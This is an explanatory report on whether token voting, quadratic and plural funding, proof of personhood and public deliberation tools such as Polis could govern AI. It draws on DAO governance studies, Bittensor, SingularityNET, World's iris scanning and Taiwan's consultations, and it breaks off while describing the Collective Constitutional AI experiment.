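# Can Token Voting, Quadratic Funding and Plural Voting Govern AI Better Than States?

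## How do token voting, quadratic funding and plural voting work, and what do they need?

Proposals for decentralized governance of AI would give large, open groups of people control over advanced AI, in place of companies or national governments. Most supporters come from the cryptocurrency world or a related circle of economists and civic technologists. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, wants AI to run on networks governed by holders of a digital token. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, wants to speed up technologies that favour defence and spread power. The economist Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, want better ways for whole publics to deliberate and vote. Critics doubt that such schemes spread power at all, or that they could restrain an unwilling company.

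Much of the dispute conflates three jobs: choosing rules, such as which tests a model must pass before release; paying for public goods like safety research, which benefits people whether or not they helped to fund it; and making powerful developers comply when compliance costs them money. A state can do all three through legislation, taxes and courts. The decentralized mechanisms are narrower. Token voting, quadratic voting and plural voting are ways of choosing rules, and quadratic funding is a way of paying for public goods. None of them can enforce compliance beyond what a blockchain can enforce by itself.

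### Votes on a blockchain

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers share, so that no single party can quietly rewrite it. Ethereum added smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run as written once their conditions are met. A decentralized autonomous organization, or DAO, is a group whose members vote on rules and spending, with smart contracts carrying out at least some of what they decide.

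Balietti, Saggese and colleagues (2025), in *Slaying the Dragon*, describe the usual procedure for token voting. A member posts a proposal, and holders of the DAO's tokens vote on it or delegate their votes to someone else. Each token usually carries one vote. If the vote takes place on the blockchain, a smart contract can put the result into effect, for example by changing a fee or releasing money. Many DAOs vote on an ordinary website to save transaction costs, but then the people in charge may not carry out the result.

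Smart contracts can enforce decisions automatically only on the blockchain. They can withhold tokens from a developer, but they cannot switch off a data centre. Even on the blockchain, enforcement depends on people. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in a fund called The DAO and took a large sum. Ballandies, Spychiger and colleagues (2026) recount in *DAO-enabled decentralized physical AI* that most of the Ethereum community chose to rewrite the blockchain's record and return the money, while a minority kept the old version running as Ethereum Classic.

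The one technical advantage of token voting is that it works without identifying the voters. A person with 100 tokens has 100 votes, whether the tokens are in one account or a hundred. But voting power then depends on wealth, and Balietti and colleagues count concentrated holdings among the main problems of actual DAOs.

### Quadratic voting

One person, one vote avoids that problem but ignores how much people care. Quadratic voting is meant to capture this without letting the rich buy the result. Each voter receives a budget of "voice credits" to spread over many issues, and casting v votes on one issue costs v² credits. *Plural Voting*, an explainer from RadicalxChange, the nonprofit that Weyl founded, lists the cost as 1 credit for one vote, 4 for two and 9 for three.

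A voter decides whether to buy another vote by comparing its price with what it is worth to her. The v-th vote costs v² − (v − 1)² = 2v − 1 credits, or about 2v. If she would give U credits to get her way and believes that one more vote has a chance p of tipping the result, that vote is worth pU credits to her. She buys votes until the price reaches that value, at 2v = pU, so she buys v = pU/2 votes. A voter with the same p who cares three times as much buys three times as many.

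Suppose 100 voters all believe that p is 1/50. Sixty mildly favour a proposal and value its passing at 100 credits each, while forty strongly oppose it and value its defeat at 300 credits each. Each supporter buys one vote and each opponent buys three, so the proposal fails by 120 votes to 60. A simple majority vote would have passed it, 60 to 40, even though it does twice as much harm as good by the voters' own valuations.

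Lalley and Weyl (2018) proved in *Quadratic Voting* that only quadratic prices lead people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. If v votes cost v³ credits, a person who cares four times as much buys only twice as many votes, and with still steeper prices the system approaches one person, one vote. If the price is close to linear, a voter who cares slightly more than the rest buys vastly more votes, and the voter who cares most decides the outcome alone.

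The proof depends on strong assumptions. Starting budgets have to be fair, for example equal, or votes will reflect wealth as well as how much people care. Voters have to agree about p, because a camp that thinks its votes are twice as likely to be decisive will buy twice as many. Each voter also has to decide alone. Lalley and Weyl report that the rule holds up well in simulations and that laboratory subjects buy votes roughly in proportion to their stakes. They still advised against using it in high-stakes politics until it has had more small-scale trials.

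Quadratic voting's weak point in a large electorate is what voters believe about p, their chance of tipping the result. Kaplow and Kominers (2016), in *Who Will Vote Quadratically?*, calculate that if winning is worth $10,000 to a voter and p is one in a million, her vote is worth one cent. That is too little to justify the trouble of casting it, so a purely self-interested voter stays at home. Those who do vote are motivated by duty or loyalty, and they are unlikely to work out that the right sum to spend is a few millionths of a cent. They might round it up to a dollar. If even a modest share of voters do that, they outweigh the careful calculators, and the outcome may resemble that of one person, one vote.

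Group loyalty is the more serious worry. People who vote heavily because their side expects it have the same effect as a conspiracy, and nobody has to police them. Kaplow and Kominers do not conclude that quadratic voting is worse than ordinary voting, since the standard theory of ordinary voting has the same weakness. But a worldwide vote on AI rules would involve so many people that the optimality theorem would no longer predict how they vote.

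### Quadratic funding

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl, in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, applied the same idea to money. Their starting point is the free-rider problem. A donor to a public good weighs only her own benefit, so she stops giving when another dollar is worth less than a dollar to her, even if it would be worth a hundred dollars to everyone together. Quadratic funding corrects this with a matching fund from a foundation or a government. The project receives:

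total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where each c is one person's contribution. The matching fund pays the difference between that total and what the donors gave.

| Who gives | Calculation | Project receives |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people, $1 each | (100 × √1)² | $10,000 |
| 1 person, $100 | (√100)² | $100 |
| 1 person posing as 100, $1 from each account | (100 × √1)² | $10,000 |

In every row, the donors give $100 in total. When a hundred people give it between them, the fund adds $9,900, because a hundred separate gifts are evidence that many people share the benefit. If one of them gives an extra cent, the total rises by about a dollar, so her decision takes into account the benefit to the other ninety-nine. A lone donor gets no match, because her gift gives no evidence that others benefit. If everyone acts independently and in their own interest, and ignores the cost of the subsidy, the formula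 gives every project the economically ideal level of funding without anyone having to decide in advance which projects deserve money.

The last row of the table shows a Sybil attack, in which one person gains influence by posing as many people. If the project secretly passes its funds to the donor, she turns $100 into $10,000.

No sponsor can match without limit, so Buterin and colleagues also describe a version that pays a fraction α of the quadratic total plus 1 − α of the plain sum of gifts. This reduces the theft but doesn't end it. At α = 0.1, the hundred fake donors still collect $1,090 for their $100. Even two accounts make a profit, which grows with the amount they give until the fund is empty.

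Real people can do the same by agreement. Buterin and colleagues imagine a cartel of a hundred members who each give $1,000 at α = 0.1, collect about $1 million and split it. They take some comfort from each member's incentive to cheat. A member who secretly gives nothing keeps her $1,000, loses only about $200 of her share and ends up about $800 ahead, so the cartel should fall apart as others copy her. But this depends on secrecy, and on a public blockchain the members can see who paid. A smart contract could also release shares only to those who did.

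Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) showed in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding* that the proof of quadratic funding's optimality fails even when donors are only weakly coordinated, as friends or colleagues are. This is awkward for a method of funding communities, because it works as intended only when donors have no such ties.

### Discounting people who move together

Weyl and his co-authors responded by changing the formulas so that support from connected people counts for less. This is what they now call plural voting and plural funding, and it belongs to a wider programme, Plurality, for using technology to help people cooperate across social differences. (The older "plural voting", extra votes for the educated, is unrelated.)

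Buterin (2024), in *Plurality philosophy in an incredibly oversized nutshell*, argues that ten thousand people who decide separately largely cancel one another out, whereas a bloc of ten thousand who all vote the same way has far more than its share of power. N votes that move together should therefore count as only √N, which gives the bloc a weight of 100.

For funding, the simplest version adds up the gifts within each social group before taking square roots. If the hundred $1 donors all belong to one group, they count as a single $100 donor and the project receives $100. If they come from four groups of 25, it receives (4 × √25)², or $400. Miller and colleagues found that this version fails their formal tests of collusion resistance. They designed a connection-oriented version that also accounts for ties between groups, and it passed several of the tests.

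A form of it, CO-QF, is in use. Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform, ran on plain quadratic funding from 2018 and switched to CO-QF in 2023. According to *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* (Miller, Kanich and Weyl, 2024), CO-QF had by then directed $2.9 million to projects and solved the problems of the old formula. The paper's evidence is interviews with members of the Gitcoin community, and Weyl helped invent both formulas. Gitcoin's use of CO-QF is a respectable pilot, but the sums are tiny compared with the cost of research on frontier AI, the most capable current models.

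The hard part is finding out who is connected. Buterin expects that if a system judged this from social media posts, people would start writing posts to look unconnected. He suggests using the votes themselves, so that the more often two people agree, the less their agreement counts. In his example, two voters who agree on a single issue win it against three who agree on almost everything. Some people will find that unfair, because the votes of a close-knit minority would count for less when its members hold views in common.

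The discount doesn't remove the Sybil problem either. In Buterin's pairwise version of quadratic funding, the amount an attacker can extract still grows with the square of the number of accounts she controls. He calls finding a better design an open research problem.

### One account per person

These rules all favour many small participants over one large one, so a person can gain by posing as several people. Some DAOs, for instance, give each account votes equal to the square root of its tokens. A holder with 100 tokens has 10 votes, but 100 votes if she spreads the tokens over 100 accounts. New accounts on a blockchain cost almost nothing. Buterin and colleagues wrote that without control of this kind of fraud, quadratic funding "simply cannot get off the ground".

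The rules need proof of personhood, a credential showing that an account belongs to one unique human, ideally without revealing which one. The largest attempt to issue such a credential outside government is World, formerly Worldcoin, which OpenAI CEO Sam Altman co-founded.

World's Orb is a metal sphere about the size of a football. It photographs a person's face and irises, checks that she has not enrolled before and issues a World ID. Torpey (2026) reports in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes Before Your Next Zoom Call* that a signed copy of the image stays on the user's phone. Nusca (2026) reports in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* that World keeps no central database of individuals and encrypts its records so that the company cannot read them. The system must still keep some record of the irises it has scanned, because the Orb can recognise a repeat visitor only by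 comparing her irises with that record.

World began by paying people in its own token, WLD, to have their eyes scanned. The token has since lost about 95% of its peak value, and the company now talks more about telling humans from bots. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) lists partnerships with video-call, dating and document-signing services, among others, but none that involves voting.

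World's enrolment figures include app users as well as people whom an Orb has scanned, but only the number of scanned people is useful for voting. In April 2025, World had 26.1 million ID holders but only 12.35 million verified humans, according to Protos' *Over half of World ID holders haven't scanned their eyeballs*. By July 2026, the figures were more than 39 million and more than 18 million, according to Eightco (2026), an investor in World's token. The verified total was under 2% of World's goal of a billion and had barely grown since April 2026, when Axios reported about 17.9 million.

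### The case against World, and its replies

Regulators and courts have objected mainly to World's collection of biometric data and its payments to users. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered World to stop scanning in May 2024 and called the collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". The Philippine regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025, saying the tokens unduly influenced users and made their consent invalid. Torpey, who lists these rulings, reports that authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against the project.

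In Kenya, people who signed up for World received tokens worth about 7,000 shillings, roughly $50, and more than 350,000 Kenyans registered within a week of the launch, according to CIPIT's *Kenya High Court's Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Amnesty International Kenya's *Statement on the High Court Ruling Declaring Worldcoin's Operations Illegal in Kenya* (2025) called the collection of biometric data predatory and said it targeted vulnerable communities. In the High Court of Kenya's *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), Justice Roselyne Aburili barred World from collecting biometric data without a proper impact assessment, or where it had used cryptocurrency to induce consent, and ordered it to delete the data it had. The Katiba Institute, which brought the case, later welcomed the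 deletion.

World's answer to its critics is mostly about privacy. Its product chief, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that users do not have to give Altman or anyone at the company their photo, and that "everything is open source and auditable". He compares the unease about the Orb to the early reaction to Apple's fingerprint reader. If the encryption works as World describes, his answer is a fair reply to the fear that a database of iris scans could be stolen. It does not address the finding in Kenya and the Philippines that people who need the money are not consenting freely.

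Payment is also a problem for the voting rules themselves. In passages that Buterin quotes, Weyl and Tang describe a dilemma in using biometrics to verify identity. A system that checks biometrics at every use, as India's national identity scheme Aadhaar does, lets its operator track people across services. A system that checks them only at enrolment, as they describe Worldcoin, allows people to sell their accounts and thieves to steal them.

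World has since added repeat checks. For video calls, it compares the Orb's face image with a live selfie and with frames from the call, and one check lasts 24 hours by default. This makes a stolen account much harder to use, but it doesn't stop a willing seller, who can take the selfie herself and then vote or donate as the buyer tells her. If people would lend their accounts for the $50 that Kenyans received for a scan, a buyer could hire a hundred real, unique people for $5,000, have each donate $1 of the buyer's money, and collect $10,000 from the matching fund in the example above.

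Worldcoin also depends on one company. Buterin discussed this problem in his essay *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?*, published in July 2023, the month Worldcoin launched. He thought proof of personhood was needed and that the Orb protected privacy better than many critics assumed. His biggest concern was that outsiders can read the code but cannot confirm that each Orb is built as its makers describe. A maker with a back door could create as many fake identities as it wanted. He also worried about people who live far from any Orb, hacked phones, coerced scans, and what iris records might reveal. He found no ideal method, and favoured combining biometrics with systems in which people vouch for one another.

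A further difficulty with AI is that the chief executive of OpenAI, one of the companies such votes would be meant to govern, co-founded the firm that would decide who counts as a voter.

Weyl and Tang prefer not to rely on a single issuer. They propose that friends, schools, doctors and employers each vouch for the part of a person's life they already know about, so that no single failure breaks the whole system. Buterin likes the idea but says voting is one of its harder uses, because a vote seems to need one agreed list of members. States have the most practice at keeping such lists, and Weyl and Tang include governments among those who could vouch.

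## Has token voting spread control over AI projects?

Ben Goertzel has argued for decentralized AI for longer than almost anyone. He popularized the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can go beyond its training about as well as people can. He also heads SingularityNET, a blockchain project founded in 2017.

His argument starts from the expectation, given in a 2024 interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Ben Goertzel and Trent McConaghy on a Crypto Merger for AGI/ASI*), that AGI would arrive within three to six years, with 2029 as his best guess. He then argues that whoever owns such a system will shape its values and take most of the gains. He doubts that later safety patches can fix this, so he wants openness and a diversity of values in the design from the start.

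He therefore proposes a network with many owners. The abstract of his March 2026 SoCal Linux Expo talk, *The Path to Robust deAGI*, describes community-owned computing hardware, blockchain votes on major upgrades, and tools that let communities audit and constrain the AI's behaviour. The aim is to prevent any single company or state from controlling AGI. In DL News' *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, he adds that political leaders would find it harder to present AI as a race between nations if AGI were a commons like the internet or Linux.

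The last step is the weak one. Goertzel himself says that power will shift if the next advances happen on the decentralized network. If closed companies make those advances first, token holders will have a vote on a system that few people depend on. He thinks his own design, Hyperon, could overtake large language models because those models generalise poorly. In 2024 he gave the example of OpenAI's o1, which did badly in obscure programming languages, but newer models have long since overtaken o1. Hyperon has not reached AGI, which he said in 2024 it could do in two years, though he warned that things often take longer.

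Even if the network did win, it would spread control only if power inside it were spread.

### SingularityNET and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

SingularityNET runs a marketplace where developers offer AI services and customers pay in the project's token. In 2024 it formed the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance with Fetch.ai, which builds software agents, and Ocean Protocol, which builds tools for sharing data, and the three projects combined their tokens. At the time of the interview, the combined tokens were worth about $4.2 billion.

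The foundations merged only their tokens. Goertzel and Ocean's founder, Trent McConaghy, explained that each foundation kept its own management and team. Holders voted on questions about the shared token, such as whether to admit CUDOS, a network that supplies computing power, while the foundations still decided what to build. Goertzel saw this as a strength because a common token gave the projects a reason to cooperate without putting any of them in charge of the others.

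It also left nobody with the authority to settle a dispute. Ocean withdrew from the alliance in October 2025. *Beyond the Token Merger*, an apparently AI-written analysis by Hayes, relays Ocean's account that Fetch.ai pressed it to convert a treasury of Ocean tokens into the shared token, and that Ocean refused because the treasury belonged to an independent body. Fetch.ai and SingularityNET dispute Ocean's criticisms of how they ran the alliance.

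Goertzel plans to give token holders more power on a new blockchain, ASI:Chain. They would back the operators who run the network, and time locks would delay rule changes. According to Hayes, ASI:Chain was still a test network for developers in July 2026. The alliance has not produced a general-purpose model that competes with frontier AI.

### Bittensor

Bittensor has gone further in using tokens to direct AI work. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (2026) counts 128 active "subnets", each devoted to a task such as generating text or predicting how proteins fold. Within a subnet, "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. The network creates new tokens, called TAO, and gives 41% to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's owner. In March 2026, all TAO together were worth about $3.4 billion.

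A validator's influence depends on its stake, the TAO it and its backers have locked up. The software finds the stake-weighted median of the validators' scores, clips scores that deviate from it, and pays validators more the closer their scores are to it. Suppose one validator holds 51% of a subnet's stake and gives a miner 2 out of 10, and the others all give 8. The median is 2, so the miner earns little and the other validators lose income for disagreeing, even if they are right.

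Stake in Bittensor is highly concentrated. In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed daily records for 121,567 wallets in all 64 subnets that existed between March 2023 and February 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. Miners can work with little stake, which inflates that figure, but among validators alone the richest 1% still held a median of 66%. In more than half of the subnets, under 1% of wallets could form a majority by combining their stake.

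Stake also predicted rewards better than performance did. Among miners, reward had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8 with stake but only 0.1 to 0.3 with performance score. Validators assign those scores, so they measure agreement more than quality.

Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI company. Wallets don't correspond exactly to people, because one person can own several and a validator's stake may belong to many backers who can withdraw it. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. The data end the day before Bittensor changed how it divides rewards among subnets, so they may not describe the network today.

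Control over the network's rules is even more concentrated. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, the Opentensor Foundation holds three keys that control software upgrades and protocol changes, and "there is no on-chain voting today". There was some in December 2024, when an earlier version of *Governance* described a Senate of the validators with the most stake, which had to approve proposals from the foundation's three-member "Triumvirate". Bittensor has since removed the Senate.

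Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated in August 2026, describes a replacement governance system that the network has not yet deployed. A selected group of at most 20 people could submit proposals, and two of the three Triumvirate members would have to approve them. At most 32 reviewers, chosen for their large stakes or valuable subnets, could then cancel a proposal by a 51% vote. If they did nothing, it would take effect within two days. This would limit the foundation's power, but ordinary token holders would still have no direct vote.

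Bittensor has produced the strongest evidence that an open network can train a large model. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no permission to join. The model performed about as well as models of similar size trained in data centres, including LLaMA-2-70B. But Meta released LLaMA-2-70B in 2023, so Covenant-72B was years behind the frontier when it appeared. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* estimated that earlier models trained over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computing power of frontier models such as Grok 4.

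The team behind Covenant-72B then left Bittensor. In April 2026, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, said that Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves kept control of the network and had taken "punitive actions" against the company. TAO fell 15% before partly recovering. Dare alleged that Steeves had cut off rewards to Covenant's subnets and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. Steeves replied, in The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, that he had no power to suspend rewards. The published reports do not settle who is right about Steeves's actions. Bittensor's own documents support Dare's wider complaint about control of the network, since they show that three keys control changes to the rules.

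### NEAR and Emad Mostaque

Illia Polosukhin, who co-wrote the 2017 paper behind today's language models, co-founded the NEAR blockchain. He promotes a form of decentralization called "user-owned AI", which in practice mostly means that people keep control of their data. NEAR offers private access to models that others have trained and has no frontier model of its own. Changes to the blockchain take effect only if the operators who stake NEAR's tokens adopt them, but that gives users no vote on how the models behave.

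Emad Mostaque led Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. He resigned in March 2024, saying that more centralized AI would not beat centralized AI, and then founded Intelligent Internet. Its releases include a medical model with 8 billion parameters, small by frontier standards, which anyone can download and run. Releasing a model this way spreads control without voting, because users can alter their own copies, though the company still decides what to train next.

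### How concentrated are votes in DAOs?

None of these AI projects has a long record of binding token votes, so the best evidence comes from DAOs that run financial services on Ethereum, such as exchanges and lending platforms.

In *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues used blockchain data from September 2025 to examine 48 active DAOs with large treasuries. In 39 of them, the top ten holders had more than half of the voting power. They attribute much of this concentration to registration, staking and delegation, which DAOs introduced for good reasons.

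Registration is meant to keep ineligible tokens, such as those in the DAO's own treasury, out of the vote. Of the 48 DAOs, 36 require it, and on average, only 21% of eligible tokens in those DAOs are registered. Many of the rest are held on exchanges or in lending programs, where their owners can earn a return but usually cannot vote. In 14 DAOs, more tokens are held this way than are registered.

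Staking makes voters lock up their tokens, so that they share the consequences of their decisions. At Curve, an exchange, a member must lock her tokens for four years to get the most votes. Many members instead give their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them and issues a tradable substitute. The members keep most of the income and the intermediary gets the votes. One intermediary, Convex, controls 53% of the votes in Curve and 46% in another DAO, Frax.

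Delegation raises turnout but tends to concentrate votes among a few delegates. In about a fifth of the DAOs, the top ten delegates held at least five percentage points more of the vote than the top ten direct voters. The gap was widest in the DAO of the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin, at 19.5 points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made almost no difference.

Messias and Ide (2025), in *Fairness in Token Delegation*, found the same pattern in voting records up to June 2025. Sixteen delegates held half of the delegated votes at Uniswap, the largest decentralized exchange, and thirteen did at the lending platform Compound. They partly blame Tally, a website where people choose delegates, because by default it lists those with the most votes first, which helps them gain more. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the pattern and did not test a different ranking. Their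 conclusion that delegates often have different priorities from the people they represent is weaker, because it relies on a language model's reading of forum posts from just 391 accounts.

*Who to regulate?*, a study by Born, Gati and colleagues for the European Central Bank, tried to identify the large token holders in Uniswap, Aave, MakerDAO and Ampleforth in late 2022 and again in May 2023. The top 100 addresses held more than 80% of the tokens in each project. Around half or more of the tokens belonged to the projects themselves or were held on exchanges, so some of the largest holders may never vote, or may hold tokens for thousands of customers. The leading voters were mostly delegates, and the researchers could not identify about a third of them. According to The Defiant's *ECB Study Concludes DeFi DAOs Aren't as Decentralized as They Claim*, Uniswap's top voter in both periods was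 the venture capital firm a16z.

A vote also matters less if the important decisions are made elsewhere. Han, Lee and Li (2025), in *A Review of DAO Governance*, point out that Uniswap's token holders neither proposed nor voted on some of its biggest upgrades. A company, Uniswap Labs, mainly developed those upgrades. An AI project's token holders could easily end up voting on grants while a company decides what to train.

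### Why tradable votes end up with the rich

The simplest reason is that anyone with enough money can buy votes. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. Ten of the attacks involved buying enough tokens to win a vote and take the treasury. Buyers don't have to keep the tokens afterward. At Aave, someone bought a large holding and kept it only while two votes took place.

Borrowing tokens is cheaper still. In a 2021 essay, *Moving beyond coin voting governance*, Buterin argued that a token combines a financial stake with a right to vote, and that markets can separate the two. A person who borrows tokens, votes and returns them has power over the project without sharing in the loss if its value falls. Exchanges can also vote with tokens that their customers have deposited. In 2020, several exchanges did this to help the entrepreneur Justin Sun take control of the Steem blockchain.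 In 2022, Binance registered to vote at Uniswap but withdrew after an outcry.

Small holders also have little reason to resist. Suppose a thousand people each hold 0.1% of a DAO's tokens, and a proposal would destroy $10 million of its value, or $10,000 per holder. If a holder thinks her vote has a 1 in 100 chance of deciding the outcome, voting against it is worth only $100 to her, and a bribe of $101 should win her over. An attacker could buy 501 votes for about $50,600 and cause $10 million of damage. Many holders don't vote even when no one bribes them. Han and colleagues report that turnout in DAOs is about as low as among small shareholders, and that some DAOs therefore set no minimum turnout.

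Insiders also start with an advantage. Projects usually reserve tokens for founders, staff and early investors, who can sometimes vote with them before fully earning them. Pahari and colleagues found unearned tokens registered to vote in five DAOs. Nineteen of the 48 DAOs can create unlimited new tokens, diluting everyone else's share.

Large holders are not always bad for a project, since they lose most if it fails, but some could still profit from a proposal that harms it. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance*, a paper in the journal Management Science, models this trade-off, in which the danger is greatest when a holder's stake is medium-sized. Suppose a proposal gives one large holder a private gain of $7 million but destroys $10 million of the DAO's value. If she holds 45% of the tokens, she can buy another 5% to pass the proposal, bear half of the loss and come out about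 $2 million ahead, minus the cost of pushing up the token price. If she holds 80%, her $8 million share of the loss exceeds her gain. If she holds 5%, she would have to buy so many tokens that the price would probably rise too far for her to profit.

Data from 570 DAOs between 2020 and 2024 fit the model. When the concentration of voting power rose by one standard deviation, the value of assets deposited in a DAO grew 3.9 percentage points less per week. Growth was slowest where the largest holders had middling shares. These findings are mainly correlations. Deposits also reflect customers' trust in a financial service, which is a poor guide to whether an AI project's decisions are good for outsiders.

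Buterin also points out in his essay that token voting favours token holders over everyone else a project affects. An AI project could affect almost everyone, so even if tokens were distributed equally among investors, most of the people affected would have no vote.

### Which repairs have people tried?

The evidence is strongest for locking tokens. In Pahari and colleagues' sample, none of the DAOs that require staking had been attacked by someone buying votes. In the Management Science data, deposits grew 5.6 to 7.2 percentage points faster per week in DAOs with staking than in those without. At Curve, however, locking keeps attackers out but gives the votes to an intermediary.

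DAOs have also tested delegation widely, with the disappointing results above. Letting a holder divide her votes among several delegates looks promising, but the evidence comes from a single case. 0x was the only DAO in the sample that allowed this, and also the only one where delegated votes were less concentrated than direct ones.

Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each Bittensor wallet at the 88th percentile. When applied to past data, the cap raised the number of wallets needed for a majority. In practice, without proof of personhood, a large holder could evade the cap by splitting its stake across many wallets (a Sybil attack).

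Adding a second chamber alongside the token holders, with one vote for each verified member, would address this directly. Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, has tried this with its "Citizens' House", which has mostly voted on grants. But identity checks can shrink the electorate. Goldfinch, a lending DAO, requires them before anyone can vote, and only 0.43% of its tokens are registered.

Projects can also base votes on reputation, which members earn by contributing and cannot sell. This stops people from buying votes, but someone has to decide which contributions count, and early members may gain a lead that newcomers can't close. None of the large studies here measures whether reputation voting spreads power. Buterin favours votes based on personhood or participation, together with limits on what token holders can decide and rules that make voters bear the consequences of bad decisions.

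Supporters of token voting can fairly point out that control is also concentrated at the companies building frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders control a majority at its parent company, Alphabet. A DAO in which ten voters hold a majority spreads power more widely than either company. Its votes are also public, which allowed researchers to measure how concentrated they are.

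DAOs compare less well with public companies on accountability. Shareholders in public companies have protections that DAOs lack, including disclosure rules and directors' legal duties, as The Defiant notes in its account of the European Central Bank study. Small token holders often cannot find out who outvoted them, whereas a small shareholder who thinks that Meta's directors have broken their duties knows whom to sue.

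## Can organized public input set the rules for AI models?

Token voting gives a say to people who own part of a project. In *Plurality*, Weyl and Tang start instead from the people a technology affects. They look for a path between "techno-libertarianism and centralized AI governance" and draw heavily on Taiwan's experience. AI companies have since used some of the same tools to ask the public how chatbots should behave.

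### What Plurality rejects

In *Why I Am a Pluralist*, Weyl (2022) objected to the two main directions information technology was then taking. He associated AI with "totalism", in which one system decides for everybody, and blockchain projects with "atomism", in which society is a collection of separate individuals. He thought both ignored the groups people belong to. He wanted institutions to recognise those groups, let them run their own affairs, and give more weight to decisions that many different groups accept. If two policies each had 60% support, Weyl would prefer one with supporters in every group to one whose supporters all came from a single camp.

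The programme also differs from libertarian crypto on how to protect people. Libertarians rely mainly on exit, the right to leave a system that treats you badly. Exit works less well for AI, because people can stop using a chatbot but can't easily avoid employers and banks that use AI. Weyl thinks that relying on exit leads to conflict, rule by experts and AI leads to authoritarian control, and democracy in its present form will stagnate.

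Weyl and Tang therefore want to improve states rather than replace them. Buterin describes Tang's "fork-and-merge" strategy, which came from g0v, a Taiwanese community of volunteer programmers. The volunteers built better versions of government websites at nearly the same addresses, with a zero in place of the "o". When a version became popular, the ministry often merged its code into the official site. The volunteers didn't need to raise taxes or pass laws because they worked with a government that could, but the ministry decided what to merge.

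Buterin's 2024 essay on the book is sympathetic, but he doubts that its ideas belong together. For example, a person can want voting rules that give blocs less weight and still believe that great works come from a single author. He also thinks the philosophy can support opposite conclusions, since it might favor billionaires for adding variety to a world of similar nation-states, or active states for adding variety to a world of similar billionaires. He thinks the book lacks an account of what makes some ideas better than others, rather than just more diverse, and suggests adding prediction markets, where people who are wrong lose money.

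Buterin's discussion of growth bears most directly on AI. If technology improves faster and faster, a small lead can grow until one actor is far ahead of everyone else. He thinks partial ownership and democratic funding of public goods could prevent this. That seems optimistic, since someone would first have to make the leader share. He recommends early trials in social media, blockchain communities and local government.

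### How Polis finds agreement

Buterin estimates that the success of governance depends about 20% on the formal voting rule and 80% on how people communicate before they vote. Polis, an online tool that Weyl and Tang favour, is meant to improve that communication. Participants write short statements about an issue and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one another's. The software places people who vote alike near each other on a map, divides them into opinion groups, and looks for statements that every group supports.

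It scores each statement by multiplying together the shares of each group that agree with it:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

Suppose 700 of 1,000 participants belong to one group and 300 to another. A statement that appeals to 95% of the large group and 20% of the small one has 72.5% support overall but scores 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19. A statement that appeals to 70% of each group has slightly less support overall but scores 0.49 and ranks far higher. This scoring is a simple form of Weyl's principle about agreement across groups.

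The score protects only groups that the software detects. A minority whose members vote like everyone else on most statements will not form its own cluster, so the majority can still outvote it on the one issue where it differs. Giving groups a near-veto also has drawbacks. Weyl concedes that the best-known institutions of this kind, such as the US Senate, may not protect the minorities who most need protection.

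### What happened in Taiwan

In 2015, g0v volunteers and government officials used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber as part of a consultation process called vTaiwan. Anyone interested could take part online, so the participants were not a representative sample. The government later created a category of taxi that passengers could book through an app, while still requiring professional drivers. vTaiwan's conclusions did not bind the government, and critics have complained about this ever since.

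Taiwan has also used quadratic voting in its Presidential Hackathon, an annual contest for public-interest projects. The public helps choose among the entries, and the winners receive a promise of government support instead of prize money. The contest helps officials find good ideas, but it does not regulate anyone.

Taiwan's 2024 assembly on online fraud and information integrity came closer to regulating technology companies. The digital ministry sent text messages to randomly chosen residents, then selected several hundred respondents who together resembled the population. They met online in small groups to discuss the problem, including fake celebrity endorsements in scam advertisements. That summer, the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that requires large platforms to verify who is paying for advertisements.

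The assembly gave the government evidence that strict rules would be popular, though scams were already a political problem and the legislature might have acted anyway. The platforms have to comply because of the statute. Taiwan's experience therefore supports Weyl and Tang's case for working with states, but gives little support to the idea that deliberation could work without them.

### A constitution from a thousand Americans

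The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works with AI companies and governments, organises alignment assemblies, structured public deliberations about how to build or regulate AI. Its later Global Dialogues regularly ask people in many countries about AI. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the project's best-documented attempt to change a model, a 2023 experiment with Anthropic.

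Anthropic already trained its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of principles its staff had compiled from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The experiment replaced that list with one from the public. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population on age, gender, income and geography, though it could not match them on race. The organisers excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such people had given poor answers in a pilot.

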